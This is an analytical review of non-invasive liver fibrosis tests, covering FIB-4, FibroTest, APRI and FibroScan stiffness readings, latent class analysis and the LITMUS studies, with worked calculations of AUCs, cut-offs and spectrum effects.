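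The AUC was 0.765 for separating Ishak stages 4 to 6, roughly advanced fibrosis, from stages 0 to 3.

A patient aged 60 with an AST of 45, an ALT of 50 and a platelet count of 200 has a FIB-4 of (60 × 45) / (200 × √50) = 2,700 / 1,414 = 1.91. A patient aged 40 with the same blood results has a FIB-4 of 1,800 / 1,414 = 1.27. Doctors assessing fatty liver disease usually take a value below 1.3 to mean that advanced fibrosis is unlikely, so they would reassure the younger patient but not the older one. Even if the younger patient's blood results stayed the same, the score would rise above 1.3 at age 41.

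Age predicts fibrosis in a group because older patients have usually had more time to develop scars. For any one patient, though, it shows only how common scarring is among people of that age.

### Two cut-offs and the patients between them

FIB-4 has a lower cut-off for ruling out advanced fibrosis and an upper one for ruling it in. Sterling and colleagues chose 1.45 and 3.25. In the patients they held back for testing, 90% of those below 1.45 did not have advanced fibrosis and 65% of those above 3.25 did, according to QxMD's medical calculator page, *FIB-4 for Noninvasive Diagnosis of Hepatic Fibrosis*. The lower cut-off was less safe than the 90% suggests, because three in ten patients with advanced fibrosis scored below it (a sensitivity of 70%). They made up only a tenth of the low scorers because most of the patients tested didn't have advanced fibrosis.

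A score between the cut-offs is inconclusive, and the patient needs another test. *Development of a simple noninvasive index to predict significant fibrosis in patients* reports that 198 patients, or 71% of the validation group, scored outside this range, and that FIB-4 classified 87% of them correctly. About 26 of those 198 patients were therefore misclassified, and the other 29% of the group had inconclusive scores.

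*The impact of liver disease aetiology and the stages of hepatic fibrosis* (Sebastiani, Castera and colleagues, 2011) applied several scores to 2,411 patients from nine European centres. The table shows the share of patients whose scores fell between the two cut-offs in this study and in the original studies.

| Score and patients | Target | Cut-offs | Share in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FibroTest, second Paris group | F2 or more | 0.10 and 0.60 | 54% |
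| FIB-4, Sterling and colleagues | Ishak 4 or more | 1.45 and 3.25 | 29% |
| FIB-4, Sebastiani and colleagues | F2 or more | 1.45 and 3.25 | 40% |
| APRI, Sebastiani and colleagues | F2 or more | 0.5 and 1.5 | 32.5% |
| APRI, Sebastiani and colleagues | Cirrhosis | 1 and 2 | 13.3% |

Sebastiani and colleagues count classifying every patient as an advantage of FibroTest. It did so because they used a single cut-off, 0.48 or 0.49 for significant fibrosis. A single cut-off would also let FIB-4 classify every patient, but with more mistakes among those with intermediate scores. In the second Paris group, two cut-offs left 54% of patients unclassified but misclassified only four of the other 62.

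The nine-centre study's error rates for FIB-4 also need caution, because its reported specificity for significant fibrosis falls from 65% at the lower cut-off to 60% at the upper one. This is impossible if both figures describe the same patients, since anyone without significant fibrosis who scores below the lower cut-off also scores below the upper one.

### The mix of stages

FibroTest provides an example of the spectrum effect. In their 2004 overview, Poynard and colleagues pooled data from 1,270 people with hepatitis C and found an AUC of 0.78 for significant fibrosis. When they added 300 healthy blood donors, the AUC rose to 0.83, and the negative predictive value at a cut-off of 0.31 rose from 85% to 91%. Sensitivity stayed at 84%, and the other figures improved because the donors were easy to rule out. The abstract gives the 91% figure, which was calculated with the donors included.

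The AUC depends on the mix of stages because FibroTest is more likely to rank a patient with significant fibrosis above one without it when their stages are further apart. In the same overview, its AUC was 0.63 to 0.71 for groups one stage apart, 0.75 to 0.86 for two stages and 0.87 to 0.95 for three. A study in which most patients are at F1 or F2 contains many pairs only one stage apart, so its AUC will be low. In the nine-centre study, about 42% of the pairs consisted of one F1 and one F2 patient.

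Poynard's group proposed a correction for this. It starts from the average stage of the patients at F2 or above and subtracts the average stage of those at F0 or F1. The group calls the difference DANA, for "difference between advanced and non-advanced fibrosis". If each of the five stages held a fifth of the patients, DANA would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The correction estimates what the AUC would have been with that even mix:

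Corrected AUC = observed AUC + 0.1056 × (2.5 − DANA)

In the nine-centre study, the average stage was 2.69 in patients with significant fibrosis and 0.79 in the others, so DANA was 1.90. The correction adds 0.1056 × 0.60, or about 0.06, to each AUC. For significant fibrosis, FibroTest's AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.76, APRI's from 0.68 to 0.74 and FIB-4's from 0.66 to 0.72. Because DANA depends only on the patients, the correction adds the same amount for every score in a study and can't change which has the highest AUC.

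The correction is more useful for comparing studies. In the 2007 meta-analysis, Poynard and colleagues found that FibroTest's AUC varied between studies by more than chance would explain. After correction, the remaining variation was small enough to be chance. The correction also removed FibroTest's apparent advantage against biopsies that had broken into more than two pieces (AUC 0.86, versus 0.78 for less fragmented ones), which was odd because a fragmented biopsy is harder to stage. The patients with fragmented samples had more cirrhosis, which made them easier for FibroTest to separate from the rest.

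However, a corrected AUC applies to a hypothetical mix of patients, and a doctor whose patients are mostly at F1 and F2 will get a different accuracy. Sebastiani and colleagues also added the 0.06 to their AUCs for cirrhosis, which is hard to justify because DANA measures the distance between patients on either side of the F2 line.

The correction also doesn't account for differences between diseases. In the nine-centre study, both FibroTest and APRI had a corrected AUC of 0.77 for significant fibrosis in hepatitis C. Among the 190 patients with inflamed fatty liver disease, FibroTest had 0.64 and APRI 0.63. In Poynard's meta-analysis, FibroTest had a corrected AUC of 0.84 in fatty liver disease, but that figure comes from two studies with 267 patients in total and has an uncertainty range of 0.76 to 0.92. All the fatty liver patients in the nine-centre study had the inflamed form, which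 probably explains some of the gap between the two FibroTest results.

Poynard, Deckmyn and colleagues (2025), in *Three Neglected STARD Criteria Reduce the Uncertainty of the Liver Fibrosis Biomarker*, recommend a different remedy, a weighted AUC that averages the results for every pair of stages. This reduces the influence of the mix of stages. But the average includes easy comparisons such as F0 with F4, which few doctors need a blood test to make, so a weighted AUC isn't directly comparable with an ordinary one.

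### The dispute over the middle stages

Several liver specialists accepted that blood scores could recognize a healthy or cirrhotic liver but thought they were poor at identifying the stages in between. Rockey and Bissell, quoted by Poynard and colleagues in the 2007 meta-analysis, argued that a doctor deciding on treatment has to tell minimal disease (F0 or F1) from intermediate disease (F2 or F3). They wrote that the blood tests of the time were not good enough to do this and that patients still needed a biopsy.

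Poynard and colleagues replied that the critics had confused intermediate stages with adjacent ones. Any test does worse on neighbouring stages than on distant ones. If the middle of the scale were a special weakness, FibroTest would separate F1 from F2 less well than it separates F0 from F1 or F3 from F4. In the pooled data of 3,282 patients it didn't:

| Stages compared | FibroTest AUC |
|---|---|
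| F0 and F1 | 0.62 |
| F1 and F2 | 0.66 |
| F2 and F3 | 0.67 |
| F3 and F4 | 0.69 |

They pointed out that biopsy also separates F1 from F2 imperfectly. Using Bedossa's virtual biopsies, they estimated that a 15 mm biopsy has an AUC of only 0.82 for this task. They divided FibroTest's AUC of 0.66 by 0.82 and got 0.80, which they called acceptable.

Dividing by 0.82 overstates the test's accuracy, because even a coin toss would score 0.5 / 0.82 = 0.61. If 0.82 is the most a perfect test could reach, the Mehta assumptions about unrelated errors imply a true AUC for FibroTest of about 0.75.

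The table shows that the middle stages are not uniquely hard for FibroTest, since it does no better at telling F0 from F1. But Rockey and Bissell's practical complaint still holds. Doctors generally began treating hepatitis C at F2, so they needed to tell F1 from F2. An AUC of 0.66 means that if you take one patient at each of those stages, the test ranks them the wrong way round about a third of the time.

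### When FibroTest and biopsy disagreed

Thierry Poynard, who initiated the study behind FibroTest, consults for BioPredictive, the company that sells the test, and has a capital interest in it. In 2004 his group published a study of 537 people with hepatitis C who had had both a biopsy and the blood test, which included ActiTest, a companion score for inflammation. *Assessment of Liver Fibrosis*, a 2008 review by Poynard and colleagues, describes the findings.

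The group counted a difference of at least two stages or grades as a disagreement, and found one in 154 patients (29%). About 12% of patients had a disagreement over fibrosis alone, 12% over inflammation alone and 4.5% over both. The researchers then looked for risk factors that could explain each case:

- They attributed a disagreement to the blood test if something other than scarring had disturbed its ingredients. Inflammation elsewhere in the body can raise haptoglobin, for example, and so hide fibrosis. The destruction of red blood cells lowers haptoglobin and can produce a false alarm.
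- The disagreements they attributed to biopsy went with short or fragmented samples and with fatty livers. In earlier case reports, the group had also blamed biopsy when it showed no cirrhosis in a patient with obvious signs of it, such as swollen veins in the gullet.

They attributed 97 of the disagreements to biopsy and 13 to the blood test, and could not assign the other 44. Biopsy appeared to fail more than seven times as often as the blood test. In the overview published the same year, Poynard and colleagues wrote that biopsy caused 18% of disagreements and the blood test 2%, but those are percentages of all 537 patients. As percentages of the disagreements, they are 63% and 8%.

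The group concluded that biopsy had missed inflammation in 54 of the 97 biopsy failures, understated fibrosis in 24 and overstated it in 19. The 43 fibrosis errors account for about half of the roughly 89 patients whose two results disagreed on fibrosis stage, which is a weaker result than seven to one.

Re-examining only the disagreements also favours the new test, even when the researchers are honest. When FibroTest and biopsy disagree, reviewers can either keep counting the disagreement as a FibroTest error or attribute the error to biopsy instead. When the two agree, both may be wrong, but nobody checks. The review can therefore raise FibroTest's apparent accuracy but never lower it.

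Reviewing only the disagreements would make even a coin toss look more accurate. Suppose biopsy is wrong in 100 of 1,000 patients, and a coin toss decides each patient's result on a second test. The coin would agree with biopsy in about 500 patients. If researchers reviewed the other 500 perfectly, they would find about 50 biopsy errors and count the coin as right in those cases, which would raise its measured accuracy from 50% to 55%. The other 50 biopsy errors are among the agreements, where the coin was wrong too. If the researchers reviewed every patient, the coin's measured accuracy would return to 50%.

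The criteria for blaming biopsy were also easier to meet than those for blaming FibroTest. The 2008 review estimates that only about 14% of patients with hepatitis C have a biopsy of adequate size, so reviewers could blame a short sample for almost any disagreement. In the 2007 meta-analysis, only 2% to 4% of patients had blood results that warn of a false FibroTest reading. Even if biopsy and blood test had been equally unreliable, reviewers using these risk factors would have blamed biopsy far more often.

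One of the group's findings, which compares all 537 patients, avoids this problem. Short biopsy samples were significantly more common among patients whose results disagreed than among the rest. This is hard to explain unless short samples caused some of the disagreements.

If biopsy errors caused most of the disagreements, though, FibroTest should agree better with longer biopsies. In the 2007 meta-analysis, its corrected AUC was 0.83 in the 492 patients whose samples were at least 25 mm long and 0.84 in the 2,446 with shorter ones. Sebastiani and colleagues found AUCs of 0.76 for samples over 20 mm and 0.74 for shorter ones. These results give little support to the idea that biopsy caused most of the disagreements, but they don't rule it out. Longer samples would probably raise the AUC by only a few hundredths, and a difference that small could go undetected in groups of this size.

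A fairer investigation would apply a better reference test to every patient, or at least to a random sample of those whose results agreed. Poynard and colleagues came close to proposing this in 2004, when they recommended validating new tests only against two 20 mm biopsy samples from each patient.

Poynard's financial interest seems to matter less for the AUCs than for the interpretation of disagreements. In the 2007 meta-analysis, the corrected AUC was 0.84 in studies by FibroTest's inventors and 0.85 in independent ones. For hepatitis B, *Non-Invasive Assessment of Liver Fibrosis in Hepatitis B Patients* cites AUCs of 0.83 from the manufacturer's analysis and 0.84 from another group's.

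The 2004 overview reports that FibroTest beat APRI by 0.83 to 0.74, but the patients came from the 2001 Paris study, which had supplied the data used to build FibroTest. In the nine-centre study, FibroTest's lead was smaller, at 0.70 to 0.68.

### FIB-4 by age, ethnicity and setting

Sterling and colleagues designed FIB-4 for people with HIV and hepatitis C, but doctors now use it widely for MASLD. Younossi, De Avila and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent check on that use in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Non-Invasive Tests for MASLD Across Age, Type 2 Diabetes*. They studied 18,759 adults from 41 countries, all of whom had had a biopsy, and 37% had advanced fibrosis. FIB-4's AUC for advanced fibrosis was 0.79 overall, somewhat below that of liver stiffness.

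FIB-4's AUC was 0.79 in patients under 65 but 0.70 in those aged 65 or over. FIB-4 also did worse in middle-aged patients with type 2 diabetes, while sex and alcohol use made little difference. The researchers had to vary the cut-offs substantially with age and diabetes to keep sensitivity or specificity fixed, and they suggest that doctors use age-adjusted cut-offs.

Age-adjusted thresholds would solve only part of the problem. The formula multiplies by age, so older people tend to have higher scores whether or not they have fibrosis, and a higher cut-off would remove some false positives. But a fall in AUC within the older group means that FIB-4 is worse at ranking those patients, and changing the cut-off doesn't change the ranking. Part of the fall could be a spectrum effect, if the older patients had a different mix of fibrosis stages.

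The evidence on ethnicity is less clear. Gaglio (2025) reviewed studies of FIB-4 and similar scores in African American, Hispanic and Asian patients and found mixed results in all three groups. Gaglio also reports more false positives among older adults, and calls for thresholds adjusted to age and population. The case for adjusting by age is much stronger than the case for adjusting by ethnicity. The mixed results could reflect real differences between ethnic groups, but they could also come from differences in age, diabetes or the mix of fibrosis stages. If so, using a separate cut-off for each group would wrongly treat the effects of those factors as effects of ethnicity.

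FIB-4's accuracy is still hardest to establish in family practice, where doctors most need a cheap first test. Younossi's patients had all had a biopsy, and more than a third had advanced fibrosis, a far larger share than a family doctor would expect to see. Some doctors may also have used FIB-4 to decide whom to send for biopsy. If so, patients with advanced fibrosis but a low FIB-4 would often be missing from the data, and the score's sensitivity would look higher than it is.

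## Measuring liver stiffness with FibroScan

Blood scores estimate liver scarring from substances whose levels also change with age and other illnesses. FibroScan, a machine from the French company Echosens, instead measures liver stiffness, using a method called transient elastography.

### How the measurement works

The patient lies on their back with the right arm raised, and the operator holds a probe against the skin between two ribs, over the liver. The probe taps the skin with a 50 Hz vibration, which sets off a shear wave, a slow wave in which each layer of tissue drags the next one along. The probe also sends out rapid ultrasound pulses. Ultrasound crosses tissue at about 1,500 metres per second, roughly a thousand times faster than the shear wave, so the machine can record many echoes before the shear wave has passed. Comparing successive echoes shows how deep the shear wave has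 reached at each moment, and so how fast it is moving.

The machine converts the speed into stiffness with the formula

E = 3ρv²

Here E is the stiffness in pascals, ρ is the density of the tissue (about 1,000 kg per cubic metre) and v is the speed of the wave. At 1.5 metres per second, E is 3 × 1,000 × 1.5² = 6,750 pascals, or 6.75 kilopascals (kPa). At 2.0 metres per second, it is 12 kPa. Because the formula squares the speed, a wave that is a third faster means a liver that is 78% stiffer, and a 5% error in speed causes an error of about 10% in stiffness. The formula also assumes that the liver is uniform and perfectly elastic, which is only roughly true.

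Khallafi and Qureshi describe the measured region as a cylinder 1 cm wide and 4 cm long, which has a volume of about 3.1 cubic centimetres. A good biopsy core, 20 mm long and 1.4 mm wide, contains about 0.03 cubic centimetres, so FibroScan samples roughly 100 times as much liver. That is still about one five-hundredth of the organ, all in one place, so repeating the reading at the same spot can't detect worse scarring elsewhere.

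### Accuracy against biopsy

*Prospective comparison of transient elastography, Fibrotest, APRI, and liver biopsy* (Castéra, Vergniol and colleagues, 2005) reported one of the first comparisons, in 183 people with hepatitis C. Later researchers adopted its cut-offs of 7.1 kPa for F2 or more, 9.5 kPa for F3 or more and 12.5 kPa for cirrhosis. The wave travels at 1.54 metres per second at the F2 cut-off and only 2.04 metres per second at the cirrhosis cut-off.

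Larger studies followed. Khallafi and Qureshi cite an American study of 903 people with hepatitis B or C, in which stiffness had an AUC of 0.89 for significant fibrosis and 0.92 for cirrhosis. They also cite a review of studies published up to mid-2011, which covered many liver diseases and found AUCs of 0.88 for F2 or more, 0.92 for F3 or more and 0.94 for cirrhosis.

The AUCs for significant fibrosis are at about 0.89, the maximum calculated earlier for a test compared with a biopsy that is 90% sensitive and specific. A spectrum effect or errors shared with biopsy could have raised the AUCs, so they don't show that FibroScan is nearly perfect.

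### Why the cut-offs differ

A reading of 8 kPa indicates significant fibrosis by Castéra's cut-off of 7.1 but not by the American study's 8.4. Poynard, Ingiliz and colleagues (2008), in *Concordance in a World without a Gold Standard*, preferred 8.8 because one healthy woman in 20 has a reading above 7.8 kPa and one healthy man in 20 has a reading above 8.0, so a cut-off of 7.1 would flag too many people with nothing wrong. A doctor more worried about missing cases could reasonably choose 7.1.

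The patients in a study also affect its cut-off. If researchers choose the cut-off that classifies the most people correctly, it will tend to be higher in a group where fibrosis is rare, because more healthy people could be flagged by mistake. In a small study, a few patients with readings near the cut-off can also shift it by chance.

Another cause of differences between diseases is that pathologists assign a stage mainly from the pattern of the scar, such as whether it bridges neighbouring structures, while stiffness depends more on the amount of scar. Two diseases can produce the same pattern with different amounts of scar. The best cut-offs for hepatitis B differ slightly from those for hepatitis C, and Mbaye, Sarr and colleagues (2011) suggest in *Liver Stiffness Measurement and Biochemical Markers in Senegalese Chronic Hepatitis B Patients* that this is because scarring in hepatitis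 B may be less extensive at the same METAVIR stage.

A cut-off can also stop working after a patient's disease is treated. Khallafi and Qureshi describe a study of people whose hepatitis C had been cured, in which the usual cirrhosis cut-off of 12 kPa detected only 61% of those who still had cirrhosis. Their livers had softened without losing enough scar to leave the F4 stage.

### What else stiffens a liver

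Inflammation is the most common complication in interpreting stiffness readings. Khallafi and Qureshi cite a Canadian study in which stiffness rose by 1.1 kPa for every 100-unit rise in ALT, a liver enzyme also used in FIB-4. That increase could move a patient from 6.5 to 7.6 kPa, across Castéra's cutoff for significant fibrosis. Severe inflammation can raise the reading of a patient without significant fibrosis into the range for cirrhosis. After a hepatitis B flare, readings can stay too high for three to six months after ALT returns to normal.

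Readings also rise when heart failure makes blood back up into the liver, or when something blocks the flow of bile. Eating raises them for up to two hours, so patients should fast for at least that long beforehand. Because all of these factors raise the reading, they cause more false alarms than missed cases.

The effect of liver fat is less certain. Among 343 patients with no fibrosis according to FibroTest, Poynard and colleagues found that median stiffness was 0.9 kPa higher in those who appeared to have fatty livers and 1.1 kPa higher in those who appeared to have inflammation. They identified all three conditions with blood tests from BioPredictive, the company in which Poynard has a financial interest, but found similar effects using biopsy results instead. FibroTest and stiffness also agreed less well in fatty liver disease (a kappa of 0.24) than in other liver diseases (0.40). One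 possible reason is that patients with fatty liver disease tend to be heavier, and body fat makes stiffness harder to measure.

### Failed and unreliable readings

An examination consists of at least ten valid readings, and the result is their median. Doctors usually accept the result only if more than 60% of attempts gave a valid reading and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the readings) is no more than 30% of the median. For example, if the median is 8.0 kPa and the middle half of the readings runs from 7.0 to 9.2, the spread is 2.2, or 27.5% of the median, and the result is acceptable. If the middle half runs from 6.6 to 9.4, the spread is 35% of the median and the operator should try again.

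In a series of 13,369 examinations cited by Khallafi and Qureshi, 3.1% failed and another 15.8% were unreliable, mostly because the patient was obese or the operator inexperienced. A larger probe, the XL, cut the failure rate from 59% to 4.9% among people with a body mass index over 40. However, its readings were lower than the standard probe's by a median of 1.4 kPa, almost as large as the gap between Castéra's cut-off for F2 and the one Poynard's group preferred. A doctor comparing a patient's readings over time therefore needs to know which probe produced each one.

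In a panel discussion summarized in *MRE Cut Points and Noninvasive Test Limitations in MASH* (Samala, 2026), Fernando Bril, who sees patients in an obesity clinic, warned that image quality deteriorates above a body mass index of about 40 to 45 but that the machine still produces a number. He advised doctors to look at the images and the spread of the readings as well as the number.

Poynard and colleagues tested whether the reliability rules matter. Of 2,004 patients, 604 (30%) had a stiffness reading that failed at least one rule, while only 88 (4%) had a FibroTest result that failed the equivalent checks. In the 391 patients who had also had a biopsy, stiffness had an AUC for significant fibrosis of 0.73 when the reading met the rules and 0.54, barely better than chance, when it did not. Both figures are probably too low, because half of the biopsies were at least four years old by the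 time of the scan. The delay shouldn't explain the gap between the two figures unless the patients with unreliable readings had much older biopsies.

The reliability rules check whether readings are consistent, but a liver swollen by heart failure can give ten very consistent readings that are all too high. The rules also exclude some patients more often than others. The spread of readings was too wide in 30% of patients with significant fibrosis but in only 15% of those without it. An AUC calculated without the unreliable readings therefore describes a somewhat healthier and slimmer group than the people who come to the clinic, and it doesn't help clinicians decide what to do with the patients who were left out.

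Even trained operators can differ. All the operators in Poynard's study had done more than 100 examinations, but one operator's readings agreed less well with FibroTest than the others' did. With FibroTest as the reference, the AUC was 0.70 for this operator and 0.80 for the others, even though the comparison included only readings that had passed the rules. The researchers found this difference without using biopsies. FibroTest is a blood test, so the FibroScan operator can't affect its result, and if agreement drops for one operator's patients, the stiffness readings are the likely cause. Among this operator's patients who had had a biopsy, the readings were no less accurate than other operators', but there were only 57 such patients.

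### The Senegalese hepatitis B study

Mbaye and colleagues examined 225 people in Dakar who had hepatitis B with high levels of virus but normal ALT. Most were young and slim, so obesity was rarely a problem. The researchers assumed from earlier work on hepatitis C that a reading below 7 kPa meant little or no fibrosis and a reading of 13 kPa or more meant cirrhosis. They offered biopsy only to the 80 people with readings in between and obtained 69 usable samples.

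Within that range, stiffness distinguished poorly between fibrosis stages. Fifty patients were at F0 or F1, twelve at F2, seven at F3 and none at F4. The readings ran from 7.1 to 11 kPa at F2 and from 7.8 to 12 at F3, so the two stages overlapped almost completely. The AUC for significant fibrosis was 0.61, and its uncertainty range of 0.45 to 0.77 includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. FibroTest did no better, with an AUC of 0.55. Poor biopsies are not an obvious explanation, because half of the samples were at least 30 mm long and the two pathologists agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.71).

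Much of the weakness comes from another spectrum effect, because the researchers had restricted the range by leaving out the people who were easiest to classify. When Mbaye and colleagues counted the 12 unbiopsied patients above 13 kPa as having significant fibrosis, the AUC rose to 0.76. The rise follows from that assumption alone, because each of those 12 has a higher reading than all 50 patients without significant fibrosis. The new AUC is therefore (19 × 0.61 + 12 × 1) / 31 = 0.76.

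By the same arithmetic, the AUC would be about 0.93 if all 133 people with readings below 7 kPa had no significant fibrosis. So the AUC could be 0.61 or 0.93, depending on whether the researchers leave out the extreme readings or assume that FibroScan classifies them correctly. Neither number measures FibroScan's accuracy in Senegal, which would have required biopsies from some of the people with low and high readings too. Mbaye and colleagues cite a study in Burkina Faso, another West African country, in which 70% of patients had at least F2 fibrosis and the AUC was 0.87.

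FibroTest indicated significant or severe fibrosis in 18% of the people with FibroScan readings below 7 kPa. Some of those results were probably false positives, because six of the seven men with the highest FibroTest stages had almost no haptoglobin, which raises the score. But nobody had biopsied them, and Mbaye and colleagues concluded that a reading below 7 kPa should not rule out significant fibrosis.

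Inflammation may also have contributed, although Mbaye and colleagues don't name it as a cause and had excluded anyone with raised ALT. The biopsies still showed inflammation, mostly mild, in 26 of the 69 patients. Choosing people by their stiffness readings makes this more of a problem because it favors patients whose livers are stiffer than their scarring would predict. Someone at F0 with an inflamed liver could have a reading of 8 kPa and be offered a biopsy, while someone at F0 without inflammation would probably stay below 7 kPa and be left out of the comparison.

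### Latent class analysis

All of these AUCs were calculated by treating another test, usually biopsy, as the truth. Latent class analysis is a statistical method for estimating error rates without treating any test as the truth. It assumes that every patient belongs to one of two hidden ("latent") groups, such as people with and without significant fibrosis, and finds the group sizes and error rates that best reproduce the observed test results.

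Suppose each patient has a blood score, a stiffness reading and a biopsy, and each test is either positive or negative. The seven unknowns are the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Three tests have eight possible patterns of results. The shares of patients with each pattern must add up to 1, so only seven of the shares are independent, which is just enough to find the seven unknowns. Two tests would give only three independent shares for five unknowns.

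Each pattern gives one equation. If p is the prevalence, S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sensitivities and C₁, C₂ and C₃ the specificities, then:

Share positive on all three = p·S₁·S₂·S₃ + (1 − p)(1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)(1 − C₃)

Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that within each group, one test's errors are unrelated to another's. Any agreement beyond chance then arises only because the tests all measure the same unobserved condition, and the amount of agreement shows how accurately each test measures it.

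A simplified case shows how. Half the patients have significant fibrosis, and each test is right equally often in people with and without it. If two tests are right with probabilities a and b, the share of patients on whom they agree minus the share on whom they disagree is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Suppose the results are:

- The blood score and stiffness agree on 74% of patients, a margin of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.
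- The blood score and biopsy agree on 71%, a margin of 0.42.
- Stiffness and biopsy agree on 78%, a margin of 0.56.

Multiplying the two margins that involve the blood score and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)², where a is the blood score's accuracy. Here that is 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36. If the score is better than chance, 2a − 1 is 0.6 and a is 80%. The same steps give 90% for stiffness and 85% for biopsy, without assuming that biopsy is correct.

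Fernandes, Perazzo and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Class Analysis of Noninvasive Methods and Liver Biopsy*, applied the full method to 117 people with hepatitis C in Rio de Janeiro. They used FibroScan, APRI, biopsy and ELF, a blood score based on three substances involved in building and breaking down scar tissue. For significant fibrosis, the results were plausible:

| Test | Sensitivity, biopsy as reference | Sensitivity, latent class | Specificity, biopsy as reference | Specificity, latent class |
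|---|---|---|---|---|
| FibroScan (7.1 kPa) | 87% | 92% | 71% | 79% |
| APRI (1.5) | 41% | 47% | 92% | 99% |
| ELF (9.37) | 78% | 81% | 73% | 78% |
| Biopsy | 100% by definition | 86% | 100% by definition | 91% |

All three proxies appear more accurate when the analysis allows for errors in biopsy, and the estimates of biopsy's accuracy are close to the range that Mehta and colleagues assumed.

The results for cirrhosis are much harder to believe. Biopsy's estimated sensitivity was only 30%, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 48%. Biopsy had found cirrhosis in eight patients, so this estimate implies that about 27 had it. Fernandes and colleagues point to a French hepatitis C study by Poynard's group (2012), which used the same method and estimated biopsy's sensitivity at 51%. Cirrhosis was more common among the French patients (15%, against 7% in Rio). But in the post-mortem study described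 earlier, a single biopsy detected 80% of cases.

### How shared errors mislead the method

In the simplified example, the blood score and biopsy are both wrong on the same 3% of patients, as expected by chance. Now suppose they are both wrong on 8%, while each test is as accurate as before and errors in the stiffness measurement are still independent of theirs. The blood score and biopsy then agree on 81% of patients instead of 71%. Using 81% in the same calculation changes all three estimates.

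| Test | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are unrelated | Estimate if blood score and biopsy share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood score | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Stiffness | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| Biopsy | 85% | 85% | 93% |

Stiffness is actually the most accurate test, but it now appears to be the least accurate. The two tests that share errors look better because the calculation counts all their extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. The researchers couldn't detect this from the data, because with three tests the estimates fit the results perfectly whether or not two of the tests share errors.

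Something similar could explain the cirrhosis result in Rio. Ten patients were positive on FibroScan, APRI and ELF but negative on biopsy. The model assumes the tests' errors are unrelated, which would make three false positives in the same patient very rare, so it counts nearly all ten as cirrhosis that biopsy missed. But inflammation raises both liver stiffness and AST, one of the two measurements used to calculate APRI. Some of those patients may have had inflamed livers at F2 or F3. Biopsy surely missed some cirrhosis, but probably less than 70% of it.

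Fernandes and colleagues did look for shared errors. Four tests give 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six for checking the fit. The model with unrelated errors fitted adequately, and letting any two of the proxies share errors gave similar accuracy estimates. But a good fit in 117 patients is weak evidence that the errors are unrelated, and none of the models they list let biopsy share errors with a proxy or let all three proxies share errors at once. They also could not have let every pair of tests share errors at once, because each pair adds two unknowns, one for each hidden group. Four tests form six pairs, so this would add 12 unknowns, twice the six spare numbers.

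The choice of companion tests can also change the estimated accuracy. In their 2008 paper, Poynard and colleagues estimated the accuracy of FibroScan and FibroTest without biopsy. Two tests in a single group don't provide enough information to do this, so they combined two groups of patients and added healthy people whom they assumed to have no fibrosis. At 7.1 kPa, FibroScan's estimated sensitivity for significant fibrosis was 67%, compared with 92% in Rio at the same cut-off. The patients differed, since only some of the French patients had hepatitis C. "Significant fibrosis" also meant something different in the two analyses, because in each it was the hidden condition that best explained the results of the tests included. In the French analysis, the only other test was FibroTest, which had an estimated sensitivity of 87%.

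The same difficulty is more obvious when tests are combined. *Performances of Elasto-FibroTest®, a combination between FibroTest® and liver stiffness measurements* (2012), by the Fibrosis-TAGS group, used latent class analysis to assess a new test calculated from FibroTest and FibroScan results. In 1,289 patients and 604 healthy volunteers, FibroTest alone had an estimated sensitivity of 99% for significant fibrosis. A combined test will share some errors with the tests it is calculated from, so including it in the same model as FibroTest, if the group did so, could have inflated that estimate. The group's model had a "random factor" to allow for some shared error, but this can correct only for the kinds of overlap that its formula describes.

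## The LITMUS studies: many tests against one set of biopsies

Most of the comparisons described so far tested a few proxies on one group of patients, with that study's own pathologists and often its own cut-offs. Readers then have to compare AUCs across studies to judge whether one proxy beats another, but those AUCs can differ for reasons unrelated to the proxies. LITMUS, a research programme with EU and industry funding, compared many proxies on the same patients. CORDIS's *Replacing liver biopsies with non-invasive techniques* describes the first two stages, in which the team reviewed the published evidence and then measured many markers in samples that earlier projects had stored. Doctors recruited new patients for the third stage, which produced the LITMUS Imaging Study, published in July 2026, and a larger main study, published that October.

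### The design of the imaging study

Between 2018 and 2022, liver centres in 13 countries enrolled 553 people who were having a biopsy for suspected fatty liver disease. Pavlides and colleagues analysed the 357 who had a usable biopsy and a scan within six months of each other. Half had type 2 diabetes, 94% were white, and 166 had advanced fibrosis on biopsy.

Two pathologists from a panel of ten agreed on a score for each biopsy, and the panel's chair settled any disagreement. This keeps the result from depending on one pathologist's habits, but it can't correct for a needle that sampled an unrepresentative part of the liver. The panel accepted samples 15 mm long with six portal tracts, well below the 20 mm and 11 tracts that Colloredo and colleagues recommended.

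Central laboratories measured most of the blood markers and analysed the MRI scans. If each hospital had used its own kits and software, differences between hospitals would have looked like inaccuracy in the tests. In *Breakthrough in non-invasive liver testing*, from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre in Oxford, Pavlides says that four independent laboratories handled the images. The blood testing was less independent, because Nordic Bioscience, which makes a marker called PRO-C3, ran the central blood laboratory, and Genfit calculated the results of its own blood score, NIS2+. Blinding was the main protection against bias, since neither company's staff could see the biopsy results. Operators at each hospital still took the FibroScan readings, so differences between operators could have lowered FibroScan's AUC.

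An independent statistician led the analysis. The paper's co-authors included employees of the companies behind FibroScan, NIS2+ and several of the MRI measurements. An analyst with a stake in one test could favour it through small choices, such as which patients to exclude.

The researchers also decided in advance that a test needed an AUC above 0.80 to be an acceptable replacement for biopsy. Without a fixed minimum, researchers can easily look at the results first and then call the best of them good enough. The AUC had to exceed 0.80 by more than chance would explain, so a test measured in few patients needed a higher AUC. NIS2+ had results for 221 people, and its margin of error implies that it needed an AUC of roughly 0.85 to pass. With that many people, a test whose true AUC was 0.85 would have failed about half the time.

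Even with a fixed minimum, some tests can pass by luck when a study makes many comparisons. The study tested 24 markers and scores against four conditions, giving 96 chances to pass, and the researchers didn't adjust for this. Most of the passes were clear enough that the lack of adjustment didn't matter. The least secure pass was Agile 3+ for advanced fibrosis, with a P value of 0.03.

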